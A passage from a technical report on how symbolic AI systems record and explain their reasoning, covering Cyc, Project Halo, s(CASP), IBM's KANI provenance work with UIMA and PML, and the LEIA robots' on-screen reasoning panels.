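A different kind of test rejects "White House dancing". The construction for movement would make this "dancing that's to the White House", but its logic requires a kind of thing in the first slot, such as skyscrapers, and the White House is a single building. The program rejects the reading because `isa` and `genls` do not match. This check enforces a rule for writing CycL, not a fact about whether people dance to the White House. "Skyscraper dancing" would pass it. A record of the failure would help someone maintaining the constructions, but a reader would learn little from it about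 what was wrong with the interpretation.

These tests would not resolve the trout text on their own. Both senses of "bank" would pass in "Ann waited at the bank", because people can wait in either place. The trout appears two sentences later, and each of Schneider and Witbrock's tests examines a single construction. The program does look backwards for some purposes. For example, to interpret "the end of the 2015 season" in a sports article, it searches the parse graph for a sport and stops after five candidates. But the paper describes no test that would use a later sentence to reject an interpretation of an earlier one.

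### Readings that survive and readings that disappear

If two readings of a phrase both pass, the program keeps both without trying to merge them. If a construction fails any of its tests, the program discards it. The parse graph therefore contains the successful readings and their parts, and the published design does not include a record of the failures.

This makes some mistakes hard to trace. Suppose an author makes the test for "electron transport" so broad that it also excludes a correct reading of another phrase. The parse graph will lack that reading, just as it would if nobody had written a construction for it, so the author can't tell from the graph whether to change a test or write a new construction. TEIRESIAS could help its expert distinguish such cases because MYCIN recorded which condition had failed in each rule.

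Schneider and Witbrock write their exclusions by hand and suggest that a program could learn them instead. Such a program would need examples of bad readings as well as good ones, and the discarded constructions could supply the bad ones.

Schneider and Witbrock had not rigorously evaluated the program, so how well it interprets ordinary text is unknown. They explain that evaluation is difficult because several different CycL expressions can represent the same sentence equally well, which makes it unfair to compare the output with a single correct answer. The percentage of text that receives some interpretation is easy to measure, but they found that a few careless constructions could raise it while making the interpretations worse. They planned to have people judge the program's readings of photograph captions.

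### Sixty-one million patterns for one protein name

Recording every possibility would take a lot of computing resources even for very short texts. "G12V-K-Ras" names a mutated protein, in which the amino acid valine (V) has replaced glycine (G) at position 12 of the protein K-Ras. Cyc's tagger finds six concepts for G, including glycine, gram and a measure of energy. It finds four for V, including a television series, and one each for 12 and K-Ras.

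A construction may mention a word itself instead of a concept, so each part has one more option. That gives 7 × 2 × 5 × 2 = 140 patterns to look up.

The real number is much larger because constructions usually ask for general types. A slot for an amino acid accepts glycine, and so would a slot for a molecule or a physical thing. Most concepts in Cyc have between 40 and 120 generalisations. Using the low figure of 40 and ignoring the literal words, Schneider and Witbrock calculate

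(6 × 40) × (1 × 40) × (4 × 40) × (1 × 40)

They print the result as 6,144,000, but the product is 61,440,000. With 120 generalisations per concept, the product would be 81 times as large, or about five billion.

The program avoids nearly all of these lookups. It first removes everything from the text except fixed strings, which here leaves only a hyphen, and checks whether any construction has that outline. It then checks a version in which every slot accepts anything. It tries specific types only if both checks succeed, and then only types that some construction uses. It finds only one interpretation, which is correct.

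At 100 bytes per entry, a list of all 61 million patterns would take about six gigabytes for one protein name. It would also be a poor record of the program's reasoning, since the program never examined most of the patterns. Keeping the constructions that the program applied and then rejected would be much more useful. Schneider and Witbrock do not report how many there were.

### What the inference engine keeps about dead ends

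Cyc's language program depends on its inference engine, which answers queries in CycL and retains more of the abandoned work. The engine has three layers. A Worker carries out individual steps, a Tactician chooses the next step, and a Strategist chooses the Tactician and stops it if it uses too much time or memory.

For each query or part of a query, the Worker creates what Cycorp calls a "problem". This stores the question, its links to other problems, and the "tactics" that apply to it, which are units of work the engine has done or could still do. As it works, Cyc therefore keeps a record of the lines of reasoning it has tried and those it has not. According to Siegel and colleagues, this record lets the engine resume without repeating any steps if a user gives Cyc more time.

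They also describe the stores that hold these results as "ephemeral", meaning that the stores exist only in the computer's working memory. A specialist can examine a store with the tool described in Cycorp's *Inference browser*. The tool shows which rules and facts the engine used, which contexts it could access, and how long each step took. It works whether or not the query succeeded. Cycorp warns that it takes "a great deal of practice" to understand everything on the screen.

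Cyc's transcripts log changes to the knowledge base, and Cycorp uses them to keep several running copies of Cyc the same. The knowledge base keeps the support for conclusions that Cyc has added to it. One component learns from experience which search paths tend to be productive, so past searches influence later ones. The published descriptions do not mention saving failed lines of reasoning as assertions in CycL. According to Lenat and Marcus, the language could express them, since it can describe what the engine is trying to do at any moment and why.

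Someone debugging a failed query may get more help from a few plausible proofs that almost succeeded than from a complete list of dead ends, because an almost complete proof identifies a fact or rule that may be missing. Researchers working on PowerLoom, another reasoning system, built a tool that looks for a few such proofs and used it on a version of Cyc's knowledge base with over a million facts. The engine's own dead ends might not include an almost complete proof, especially if the engine ran out of time before reaching the right part of the search.

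### Project Halo: chemistry professors grade the explanations

Cyc's explanations were tested unusually carefully in the early 2000s. Vulcan, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's company, wanted to build a "Digital Aristotle", a program that could teach science and help researchers. As a pilot, it paid three teams to put 70 pages of a chemistry textbook into a knowledge base and then have their systems take an exam. They came from Cycorp, the research institute SRI International (with partners at Boeing and the University of Texas) and the German company Ontoprise.

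The teams had four months. Vulcan then locked the systems away on its own computers and released 100 new questions in the style of the Advanced Placement exam, which American school students take for university credit. Half were multiple choice, 25 asked for detailed answers, and 25 were broader questions that Vulcan designed to be too hard. Each team spent two weeks translating the questions into its own formal language, so the systems did not have to read English. A committee checked that the translations gave no hints.

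Three chemistry professors graded the results independently. The exam had 168 separately marked parts, and for each part a system could earn up to one point for the answer and up to one for the explanation. Barker, Chaudhri and colleagues (2004), in *A Question-Answering System for AP Chemistry*, describe SRI's system and report the totals:

| Team | Answers | Explanations | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
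| SRI | 49% | 36% | About 5 hours |
| Ontoprise | 44% | 32% | About 2 hours |
| Cycorp | 37% | 24% | Over 12 hours |

Barker and colleagues estimate that 49 percent corresponds to a 3 on the exam's five-point scale, enough for credit at many universities. The comparison is rough because the pilot covered only part of the syllabus.

The explanation scores partly reflect the answer scores, because the graders rarely gave points for explaining a wrong answer. Dividing each team's explanation score by its answer score helps to separate the two. For every 10 points on answers, SRI and Ontoprise each earned about 7.3 on explanations, and Cycorp earned 6.5. Cyc's explanations were therefore weaker even after allowing for its lower accuracy, but the difference is smaller than it appears in the table.

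Cycorp also lost points on multiple-choice questions for a reason unrelated to chemistry. Cyc first tried to prove one option right, and if that failed, it tried to prove the others wrong. Sometimes several options remained and it returned more than one letter, and the graders gave no credit for those answers. On the detailed questions, Cyc scored slightly better than the other two systems.

### Sixteen pages of correct reasoning

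The professors seldom found mistakes in Cyc's explanations, but they complained that the important chemistry was hard to find among trivial steps. Cyc could put any detail of its reasoning into English, and it tended to do so, including every line of arithmetic. Some explanations ran to more than 16 pages, although one grader remarked that no question on the exam needed more than half a page.

All three systems started from a record of the rules they had used, but they did different things with it. All three teams knew, as MYCIN's developers had found, that such a record is a poor explanation by itself.

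Cycorp generated English for everything automatically and tried to filter out the uninteresting parts. SRI did the reverse. Its engineers chose which facts deserved an explanation and wrote the English for each, with one text to introduce a step, another to conclude it, and a list of the facts to explain in between. One multiple-choice question asks what happens when someone mixes solutions of nickel nitrate and sodium hydroxide. SRI's system explained that:

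- the two compounds exchange partners, producing nickel hydroxide and sodium nitrate
- according to a table in the textbook, nickel hydroxide does not dissolve in water
- nickel hydroxide therefore forms a solid precipitate.

SRI's explanations, which the graders liked best, took about three person-months to write. Barker and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the system checks that the English text matches the formal rule. If an engineer corrected a rule but forgot to update the text, the system would still explain the old version. The supporting facts in an explanation may also differ from the ones the system used to reach its answer.

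Ontoprise's method comes closest to recording a system's reasoning in the language of its knowledge. As the system answered a question, it logged each successful rule, with the values used, in the same formal language as the chemistry. A second round of reasoning then applied 138 explanation rules to the log. For example, one rule matched an entry for calculating an acid's strength and turned it into a short account of the equation and the numbers. The team had hoped to use this second round to remove repetition and adapt explanations to the reader, but ran short of time and mostly filled in templates.

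Even so, none of the three systems could reason about its own methods. One question asked for the pH of an extremely dilute solution of phenol, a weak acid, and for an explanation if the result was unreasonable. The usual shortcut ignores the hydrogen ions that come from the water itself, so it gives a pH of about 7.4, which would make the acid solution slightly alkaline. To explain this, a system has to detect that its calculation relied on an assumption that is false in this case. All three did badly on the question. They had recorded the steps of their calculations, but their knowledge bases did not contain the assumptions behind the methods.

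Cycorp's knowledge base for the pilot was about a hundred times larger than the others, but nobody could show that this had helped. A chemistry exam may be a poor test of the benefits of common sense. The size partly explained why Cyc was slow. After the exam, the teams improved their systems and ran the exam again. Ontoprise's time fell to nine minutes, while Cyc's rose to about 27 hours.

### "Complete, auditable": Lenat and Marcus's claim

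Twenty years later, Lenat and Marcus made the record of reasoning their main argument for systems like Cyc. They list 16 abilities that a trustworthy AI needs, starting with explanation. A user should be able to keep asking "Why is that?" until the answers reach basic facts, each with a known source. Language models of the time could not do this. When a physician asked ChatGPT for a reference, it invented a journal article. Lenat and Marcus write that Cyc produces a "complete, auditable, step-by-step trace" of every argument for and against an answer, including the source of each fact and rule.

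In this report's terms, they describe a justification, not a trace. An auditor can use a justification to find a premise that is false or out of date, but not to discover that the engine stopped pursuing a better argument after half a second.

The need for speed also casts some doubt on how complete the justifications are. CycL can express almost anything that people say, including nested beliefs such as what one leader wants another to fear. Lenat and Marcus concede that no fast general method exists for reasoning in a language this expressive. Cyc therefore relies on more than 1,100 specialised modules, up from 20 in 1989. One solves sets of linear equations, and another balances chemical equations. Cyc also has a general theorem prover that could in principle work on any problem. In a footnote, Lenat says that the team "quietly turned the general theorem prover off" about a decade earlier,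 because over a million queries in a row had called on it and run out of time, and that the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

The modules gain speed by skipping steps. To work out whether Austin is in the Milky Way, a theorem prover would have to go through a long chain of locations, each inside the next. Cyc stores the results of such chains in advance and looks up the answer in one step. In a justification, such a result can appear as a single item that Cycorp calls an "HL support" (for "heuristic level", the form in which Cyc stores and processes its knowledge). According to Cycorp, one such item can stand for thousands or even millions of justifications that would be impractical or impossible to write out. Cycorp guarantees that some of these items can be traced back to assertions alone, but not that all of them can.

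If Cyc wrote out the chain from Austin to the Milky Way, the chain would be a correct argument, and an auditor could check each link. But it would not show that Cyc had looked up the answer this time. That is harmless as long as the stored results are right. If a programming error has made one wrong, a newly built chain might hide the problem.

Lenat and Marcus say that Cyc often produces arguments of a hundred steps within seconds, and they admit that long chains of "usually true" statements can go wrong. If each of 100 steps holds 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, all of them hold only 37 percent of the time, so an auditor could approve every step and still have good reason to doubt the conclusion.

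The record has had at least one clear practical use at Cycorp. When Cyc gets the right answers in a new application but takes too long, the team shows Cyc's reasoning to experts and asks how they avoid so much work. Their answers often become a new module. Cyc's method for balancing chemical equations came about this way.

### Explaining what another system found

Lenat and Marcus propose combining Cyc with language models, and suggest that Cyc could supply the explanations that language models lack. They cite a medical project with the Cleveland Clinic as a precedent. Statistical analysis had linked many genetic mutations to diseases, but a large share of the links were noise. For each link, Cyc searched for a chain of causes that could account for it. In their example, a mutation lies next to a gene, the gene's protein affects a chemical reaction, and about ten steps later the patient has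 weak bones.

Researchers found the link through statistics, not through this kind of explanation. The explanation is useful because it can be tested. For example, the chain for weak bones also predicted a slightly raised level of one form of vitamin D, which researchers could look for in the patients' records. Cyc's search was also far faster when it started from a known link than when it had to propose causes unprompted.

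If Cyc explained a language model's answer in this way, it could likewise show that good reasons for the answer exist, or raise suspicion by failing to find any. But the explanation would still not be an audit of the language model, because the model might have reached the answer another way.

### s(CASP): a smaller reasoner that can explain a "no"

Does a system that explains itself need 1,100 modules? Tudor, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning*, argue that it does not. They propose s(CASP), an open-source program that works backwards from a question using a small number of general mechanisms. Two rules from their paper show how it handles exceptions:

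```
flies(X) :- bird(X), not ab(X).
ab(X)    :- penguin(X).
```

The first rule is that a bird flies unless it is abnormal, and the second is that penguins are abnormal. Given that Tweety is a bird, s(CASP) concludes that Tweety flies, and its justification includes that it found no sign of abnormality. Given that Pengu is a bird and a penguin, the query "does Pengu fly?" fails. The program can then run the opposite query, "is it not the case that Pengu flies?" This succeeds, with the justification that Pengu is a penguin and therefore abnormal.

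This directly answers McCarthy's question "Why don't I believe p?" when the program is allowed to treat whatever it cannot derive as false. Cyc's failure to find an argument for a statement is harder to interpret, because the statement may not follow from the knowledge base or the engine may have run out of time. The s(CASP) justification is still not a full trace, since it omits the attempts that failed before the proof succeeded.

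Tudor and colleagues rate both systems on Lenat and Marcus's 16 abilities and two of their own. They give s(CASP) full marks on 17 of the 18 and Cyc full marks on seven. These ratings are judgements by s(CASP)'s proponents, who had no access to Cyc, rather than test results. Some are hard to accept. Lenat and Marcus define "quantifier-fluency" as the ability to see that all Swedes share one king but not one mother. Tudor and colleagues redefine it as coping with missing information, and then mark Cyc as failing. They also give s(CASP) full marks for broad knowledge because it can obtain knowledge from language models and other sources.

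It is still unclear whether a few mechanisms are enough for a knowledge base as large as Cyc's. Tudor and colleagues say that developers keep many logic programs small because large ones become slow. Their largest response is a system that carries out tasks in a simulated home. It analyses the program in advance to remove unnecessary work, and often answers in under a second. This is promising, but a simulated home needs far less knowledge than Cyc contains.

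Their approach to language also leaves an important decision unrecorded. In their restaurant-recommendation chatbot, a language model translates what the customer types into logical statements, and s(CASP) reasons from those. If such a system read the trout text, the language model might choose the sense of "bank" during translation. The justification could not explain that choice because it would begin afterward. Semantic Construction Grammar is less fluent, but it makes the choice with explicit tests that a designer could record.

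### Cyc in 2026

Cyc is still a commercial product. Cycorp advertises Cyc's 1,100 inference engines and says they can produce arguments hundreds or thousands of steps long in real time. In 2023, Lenat and Marcus described Cyc's ability to understand ordinary language as good but still often not good enough.

They hoped that language models would help. When they asked GPT-3 to translate a question about touching a blue object into CycL, the result looked plausible, but it represented a date as the thing that touched the object. Language models have improved enormously since then, so translation should now be a much smaller obstacle. The essay's examples of poor reasoning by chatbots are also out of date, but its case for checkable arguments does not depend on them.

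Cyc has had little influence on other AI research, which Tudor and colleagues attribute partly to its being closed. They could not determine how much the knowledge base contains. Many critics cite the project as proof that hand-written knowledge cannot lead to general intelligence. After the Halo pilot, anyone could download the three chemistry systems and read the graders' comments. Outsiders have no such access to the full Cyc, so mainly Cycorp and its customers can check the claim that it is auditable.

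## The KANI project: text analysis recorded as inference steps

Cyc stores who entered an assertion and when, which is enough when a person wrote the assertion. If a program extracted it from a document, users also need to know how the program got from the text to the assertion, because it may have misread the text.

IBM, Stanford University and the research organisation Battelle worked on this problem in KANI (Knowledge Associates for Novel Intelligence), a project to build software for intelligence analysts. *Human-information interaction with knowledge associates* (2003) outlines the plan. A US government research programme called Novel Intelligence from Massive Data funded the project.

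KANI's text-analysis programs turned documents into formal statements, and its theorem prover, the Devil's Advocate, reasoned from those statements. An existing explanation system, the Inference Web, could display the theorem prover's steps, so an analyst could follow a conclusion back through the rules to the statements it started from. The explanation stopped at those statements, a gap that Ferrucci (2004) describes in *Text Analysis as Formal Inference for the Purposes of Uniform Tracing*. Yet many of the statements were a program's interpretation of a sentence and could easily be wrong.

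### Describing a program as if it applied a rule

The text-analysis programs ranged from hand-written grammars to statistical models trained on examples, and few contained anything like a logical rule. Ferrucci proposed to describe them by their inputs and outputs, regardless of how they worked internally. A name recogniser, for example, takes in text and returns the statement that certain words name a person. Another program takes in mentions of a person and a place and returns the statement that the person is located in that place. In each case, the inputs correspond to the premises of an inference and the output to its conclusion.

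These "rules" are unsound, because a name recogniser will sometimes label a company as a person. Ferrucci did not consider this an obstacle. The Inference Web only recorded and displayed inferences and did not require them to be valid.

*Encoding extraction as inferences* (Murdock, Pinheiro da Silva and colleagues, 2005) turned the proposal into a taxonomy of extraction tasks, with an inference rule for each. It also described a working system that stored the programs' behaviour as a graph of inferences. Users could browse the graph, but the researchers left automated reasoning over it to future work, so the system did not yet examine its own record as McCarthy had wanted.

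The scheme depends on separating a mention from the individual it refers to. *Overview of Component Services for Knowledge Integration in UIMA (a.k.a. SUKI)* (Ferrucci, Murdock and Welty, 2006) gives an example in which "Mr. Center", "Fred Center" and "CEO of Center Micros" are three mentions of one man. A program called a coreference resolver groups them. The same distinction applies to relations, because two sentences may both state that Center runs the company.

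As with the readings of the trout text, the record of what a program concluded stays true even if the conclusion is wrong.

### Who manages the Automated System Project?

An analyst might ask who manages the project mentioned in the phrase "Major Julian Allen, Ph.D., director of the Automated System Project". The table below shows the analysis of this phrase, using the categories of Ferrucci and colleagues. The labels P1 and O1 and the final rule are illustrative.

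| Step | Responsible program | Output | What a reader can question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Name recogniser | "Major Julian Allen, Ph.D." mentions a person | Is this one person's name? |
| 2 | Name recogniser | "Automated System Project" mentions an organisation | Is this the full name, and is it an organisation? |
| 3 | Relation recogniser | The phrase mentions a "director of" relation | Does the text state this as a fact? |
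| 4 | Relation recogniser | Allen is the director, and the project is what he directs | Does "director" describe Allen or someone else? |
| 5 | Coreference resolver | The mentions refer to person P1 and organisation O1 | Is this the same Allen as in the other documents? |
| 6 | Coreference resolver | The relation mention refers to one fact, that P1 directs O1 | Do the other mentions grouped with it state the same fact? |
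| 7 | Mapping program | `directs(P1, O1)` in the theorem prover's vocabulary | Do the two vocabularies mean the same by "director"? |
| 8 | Theorem prover | `manages(P1, O1)`, from the rule that whoever directs a project manages it | Is the rule true of this project? |

Without the first seven steps, an analyst could question only the rule in step 8 and would have to accept its premise.

Step 4 matters if the full sentence begins "Ann Reed, deputy to Major Julian Allen, Ph.D., director of the Automated System Project", because Reed may be the director. The answer "Julian Allen" looks equally convincing either way, but an analyst who opens step 4 can read the sentence and see the ambiguity. An error at step 5 could be more serious, because P1 would collect facts about two different men, even if each fact was extracted correctly.

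Levas, Brown and colleagues (2005) demonstrate this kind of checking with a related IBM tool in *The Semantic Analysis Workbench (SAW)*. They searched for a terrorist plot in 260 short documents, some of them real abstracts about nuclear smuggling and the rest invented. A keyword search for "Muhammed" found the Muhammed Book Company. After adding a name recogniser, they could search for a person called Muhammed and found Muhammed bin Harazi. They then wrote a program to extract phone calls. Clicking on an extracted call opened the source document with the relevant words highlighted, so the user could check whether the document described that call.

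The tool also listed "Abdul Ramazi" as another name for bin Harazi. Nobody could verify that from the names alone, but the supporting document stated that he used the alias.

### The common analysis structure

The text-analysis programs ran within UIMA (Unstructured Information Management Architecture), an IBM framework for combining such programs. Each program had to declare what types of information it needed and what types it produced, so the project could treat programs as rules without rewriting them.

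UIMA's shared store is the common analysis structure, which holds a document and everything the programs have added to it. Most of the additions are annotations, labels attached to stretches of text. In the Apache Software Foundation's guide to UIMA, a program marks characters 12 to 26, "President Bush", as a person whose full name is George W. Bush. Later programs can use this annotation as input.

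The structure resembles Hearsay-II's blackboard, but it usually passes through the programs in an order that the developer specifies in advance. A reader who looks up why the name recogniser ran before the relation recogniser will then find that someone configured that order. A developer can also add a component that chooses the next program based on what the structure contains, much as Hearsay-II's scheduler did.

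Each common analysis structure covers one document. To combine documents, another program copied selected results into the Extracted Knowledge Database, which linked each fact to its annotations, the text they covered, the document, and the program that produced each result. The database kept only identifiers for documents and programs. A user needed a separate repository, such as the Inference Web, to find a document's full text, author, and date, or a description of a program. In the Allen example, the document's date could matter more than anything else in the record, because a man who directed the project in 1998 may have left since.

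The database's vocabulary was too simple for much reasoning, so a component called KITE translated the facts into the theorem prover's vocabulary and recorded which source items each new statement came from. *Obtaining Formal Knowledge from Informal Text Analysis* (Murdock and Welty, 2006) explains why the translation required more than a dictionary lookup. For example, the extraction programs wrote a date as one string, but the theorem prover needed separate statements for the year, month and day. It also distinguished a period of time from a description of that period.

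Translation also let KANI's developers catch mistakes, much as Cyc rejects a reading that implies something false. If one program labelled "Ronald Reagan" as a person and another extracted the statement that an aircraft was located in "Ronald Reagan", the two statements together would contradict the rule that aircraft cannot be inside people. The text was probably about the airport. KITE could exclude statements until the contradiction disappeared, using simple heuristics to choose which to consider first. Ferrucci and colleagues report that this made the extracted knowledge substantially more accurate. Their overview describes provenance for the statements KITE produced but not for those it excluded, so if KITE dropped the statement about the aircraft, an analyst might not find out that it had been extracted.

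### The Proof Markup Language

The Inference Web needed one format for steps from very different programs. Pinheiro da Silva, McGuinness and Fikes, in *A Proof Markup Language for Semantic Web Services*, describe the format, usually called PML. Its basic unit is a "node set", which contains one conclusion and any number of inference steps that support it. In simplified form, the entry for step 4 might look like this:

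```
Conclusion:   P1-mention is the director of O1-mention
Language:     the language of the conclusion
Inference step
  Rule:         relation argument identification
  Antecedents:  the outputs of steps 1, 2 and 3
  Engine:       the relation recogniser
  Time:         when it produced the step
```

A step can also list values substituted for variables and assumptions that the step no longer needs. Only a "direct assertion" step has a source, and in it the system accepts a statement because the source contains it. The document would therefore enter the record as a direct assertion, and its text would be the premise of the name recogniser's first step.

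PML calls anything that produces a step an inference engine, even a search engine. The developers registered each engine, along with sources and rules, in a shared directory. They had registered some of UIMA's extraction programs this way, so an explanation could identify them as it did the theorem prover.

A node set can hold several steps because several documents may support the same statement. If a conclusion needs two premises, and three documents support the first and two support the second, there are six possible proofs. De Kleer's labels would list all six combinations if each document counted as an assumption, but PML stores the three steps for the first premise separately from the two for the second and lets a program assemble whichever proof the user wants.

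A node set can also have no steps, which means it represents a goal that the system has yet to prove. Stanford's theorem prover used such node sets to pass unfinished work between its parts. For example, given the rule that Q(x, y) and R(y, z) imply P(x, z), and the fact Q(a, b), the prover could return a partial proof of P(a, z) in which R(b, z) was still unproved. PML could therefore represent unfinished reasoning, although the explanations that users saw justified answers.

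These justifications could contain hundreds or thousands of node sets. Each node set had its own web address, and the Inference Web's browser showed only a limited number of steps back from a chosen conclusion, loading more when the user moved to another conclusion. Another tool replaced runs of small logical steps with a single larger step. According to Pinheiro da Silva and colleagues, many users wanted only a list of the statements a conclusion started from and the sources of those statements.

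### What the record leaves out about a statistical program

If the relation recogniser is a trained statistical model, the record identifies the model, its input, its output and the time, but not why the model produced that output. Ferrucci accepted this from the beginning. The aim was "just enough to record the data flow" for a person to understand what had happened.

In PML, the directory can hold a pattern for a logical rule's premises and conclusion, and a checker can test whether a recorded step fits it. PML also allows "method rules", such as a statistical recogniser, whose conditions cannot be fully stated in terms of the recorded premises and conclusion. Pinheiro da Silva and colleagues had no way to check method rules, so the entry for step 4 would look as complete as one for the theorem prover but give a reader much less to verify.

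The basic format also had no field for a program's confidence or the other labels it had considered. *PML 2* (McGuinness and Pinheiro, 2007) reorganised the language into separate modules for provenance, justifications and trust. A reader could learn from a trust rating that a recogniser was unreliable, but not why it had attached "director" to Allen rather than Reed.

Missed information is harder to find than a wrong label. If the name recogniser misses a person, it adds no annotation, so there is no step to inspect. Coreference has the same problem. To save memory, one resolver kept only a limited number of individuals available for matching with later documents, and dropped those it had encountered less recently or less often. If it dropped Allen before reaching a document about "J. Allen", the database would contain two people and no record of a comparison, because none was made.

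The name of the responsible program is still useful. If a version of the relation recogniser proves unreliable, its developers can search for every conclusion that depended on it. They can also measure its accuracy without access to its internal workings, by counting how often analysts reject its steps.

### Speed, scale and the analysts' response

Murdock and Welty ran the extraction and translation software on about 75 megabytes of text and produced about two million statements. Extraction and indexing took about 38 hours, and translation with KITE took another two. Provenance at this scale was therefore feasible in 2006, and recording the translation was a small part of the work. These figures do not measure how many of the statements were correct.

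Battelle designed the interface through which analysts followed what KANI was doing. *Intelligent Interaction with Knowledge Associates* (Thurman, Chappell and colleagues, 2006) describes this interface. An evaluation with working analysts was still only planned when Cowell, Chappell and Thurman (2005) published *Towards an Adaptive Question Answering System for Intelligence Analysts*. *Knowledge-Worker Requirements for Next Generation Query Answering & Explanation Systems* (Cowell, McGuinness and colleagues, 2006) reports what analysts required of the explanation component and how they responded to it. The component's answers came with optional information on sources and assumptions, a summary, and a justification that the analyst could explore.

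The invented documents in Levas and colleagues' collection would be well suited to testing whether such explanations help analysts spot misread sentences, because their writers know what each document is supposed to mean. Researchers could plant extraction errors and compare how many of them analysts catch with and without steps 1 to 7.

### Watson and PROV

Ferrucci later led the team behind Watson, the IBM system that beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Murdock and Welty also worked on it, and the team built Watson's components as UIMA programs. For each question, Watson generated many possible answers, used separate programs to score the evidence for each, and combined the scores with a trained statistical model.

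UIMA and several of KANI's researchers directly link KANI to Watson, but this does not show that Watson adopted KANI's inference records. Such records would have explained less in Watson than in KANI, because Watson's choice of answer depended on how a statistical model weighed many scores.

PML has a clearer connection to PROV, a provenance standard that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013. Some recent formats for recording language-model agents extend PROV. McGuinness co-edited PROV-O, the version of PROV written in the web ontology language OWL, which PML also uses. An earlier W3C group had compared PML with other provenance vocabularies, including the Open Provenance Model. That model is closer to PROV in structure, so PML was at most one influence among several.

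PROV describes entities, the activities that use or generate them, and the agents responsible. In the Allen example, the annotations are entities, a run of the coreference resolver is an activity, and the resolver is a software agent. This covers the data flow that Ferrucci wanted to record, and it also works for a spreadsheet or a photograph. But PROV has no built-in terms for inference rules. It can express that the resolver used two mentions and generated one individual, but a developer has to add vocabulary to state that this step was a judgement that two names belong to the same man.

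## Language-endowed agents: displaying the trace while the system runs

KANI let analysts examine a justification after its programs had finished reading. Someone who works with a robot may need to catch a misunderstanding before the robot acts on it. Sergei Nirenburg, Marjorie McShane and their colleagues at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute build what they call language-endowed intelligent agents (LEIAs), whose reasoning appears on screen as it happens. OntoAgent is the reasoning program inside these agents.

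### One representation for language, sight and memory

A LEIA converts each sentence into a text meaning representation, which consists of concepts from a formal model of the world (an ontology). McShane (2017), in *Natural Language Understanding (NLU, not NLP) in Cognitive Systems*, gives the example "A brown squirrel is eating a nut". In simplified form, it becomes:

```
INGEST-1
  AGENT   SQUIRREL-1
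  THEME   NUT-FOODSTUFF-1
SQUIRREL-1
  COLOR   BROWN
```

`INGEST-1` is one event of eating. The agent's lexicon has three senses of "eat", but two belong to the idiom "eat away at", as in rust eating away at a pipe. The agent rejects those two because the words "away at" are missing. A developer view also shows which word produced each part of the representation and which lexicon sense supplied the meaning, so a developer can trace a wrong concept back to a lexicon entry.

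The agent stores this representation in memory, reasons from it, and converts what its cameras detect into the same form. Anyone who looks at the representation therefore sees what the agent will use in its next step and, as in Doyle's design, a mistake in it is a mistake in the reasoning itself.

The group displays these representations in what it calls "under-the-hood panels". They first appeared in the Maryland Virtual Patient, a program in which trainee doctors practised on simulated patients. The panels showed the patient's physiology, bodily sensations and thoughts, what the patient had learned, and how it had interpreted the trainee's questions. With the panels, the group hoped to earn the trust of the medical educators who would decide whether to use the program.

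### The search for Danny's keys

The 2024 conference paper *Explaining Explaining*, by Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues, demonstrates the panels with two simulated robots, a ground vehicle and a drone. A man called Danny types a message from another location, asking them to find the keys he lost in his flat. Panels next to the chat window show how each robot has interpreted the request, what it sees, its agenda, and its "thoughts". The robots reason in their formal language, so the panels show these thoughts in English for people to read.

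The ground vehicle leads the team. Because it has a helper, it puts a collaborative activity on its agenda. It selects a stored plan for finding a lost object, then checks the plan's preconditions, the information it should have before starting. It has the type of object, keys, from Danny's request, but it doesn't have a description of the keys or the place where Danny last saw them, so it asks Danny about each in turn.

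The agenda panel shows the unmet precondition when a question appears, so users don't have to type WHY to find out the question's purpose, as they did in MYCIN.

*HARMONIC* (Oruganti, Nirenburg and colleagues, 2024) describes the same search in more detail. The ground vehicle plans to start in the entryway, based on Danny's answer about where he last saw the keys. It proposes the plan to the drone, which agrees, and both leave their charging stations. Only the drone can inspect high surfaces, and only the ground vehicle can look under furniture. After each zone, the robots tell each other whether they found anything.

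When the ground vehicle detects some keys, it compares their features with the description in its memory. The features match, so it stops searching and reports the find. It tells the drone that the keys are north of the couch, because the robots navigate by compass directions, and tells Danny that they are behind the couch. The thoughts panel shows the decision to report.

Nirenburg and colleagues expect transparency to earn people's trust, and they suggest the panels as an alternative to benchmark scores for evaluating a system. But they report no user test, so the paper doesn't show whether a person can follow several changing panels while directing two robots, or whether the panels help that person notice a mistake. They also point out that adding content to an explanation does not necessarily improve it.

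### Errors that start outside the panels

The panels cover interpretation, reasoning and planning. They leave out the parts built by machine learning, such as those that control the robots' movements, which Nirenburg and colleagues call "unexplainables". The paper argues that users would gain nothing from an explanation of how a robot reaches for things or stays upright. It also counts "uninterpreted perception" among the parts that need no explanation, so the panels show what a robot takes an object to be but not how the recogniser identified it.

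This is reasonable for an arm that works. After a failure, though, the cause may lie in a part that the panels leave out. Here are three errors that could occur in a search like Danny's:

| Error | What the panels would show | How a person could notice |
|---|---|---|
| The language program takes "keys" to mean piano keys | The wrong concept in the meaning representation | By reading that panel before the search begins |
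| The recogniser labels a bottle opener as keys and gives it matching features | A representation of Danny's keys, then a sensible decision to report them | By looking at the camera image |
| The drone flies past a shelf without scanning it | A report that the zone contains no keys | By checking the drone's path |

In the second and third cases, every displayed step follows correctly from the one before, so the panels could make the wrong report more convincing. They would still narrow the search for the cause, because a person who knows that the keys are on the shelf can see that the reasoning was sound and the fault must lie in the robot's perception or movement. To narrow the search further, the system would have to keep the camera image, the robot's path and the recogniser's confidence with each representation. KANI kept similar links from its statements to the source text.

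Some of the missing information would be easy to show. Oruganti and colleagues report that the researchers chose the search zones and the points within them by hand. The robots' control layer uses behaviour trees, which are explicit diagrams of priorities. Each robot's tree puts avoiding collisions first, then the robot's own needs, then commands from the reasoning layer. A panel could display which branch was active and which points the drone had visited, without explaining any learned component.

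In a later paper also called *HARMONIC*, Oruganti, Nirenburg and colleagues (2025) make the much broader claim that people can trace, inspect and formally verify every decision, down to "individual motor commands". That is plausible for a behaviour tree, but the trees can also call on specialised policies, and a 2026 description of the system includes learned policies among its skills. If a learned skill for picking up an object closes the gripper too early, a trace can record that the tree chose the skill and what commands the skill sent without showing why it made the error.

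The published demonstrations do not test such errors. The flat was simulated, and the robot's behaviour was simplified. A second demonstration used a physical robot arm and a simulated vehicle, but QR codes on the objects linked them to their features, so the recogniser had much less opportunity to make a mistake than it would in a real flat.

### What the agents record about their own thinking

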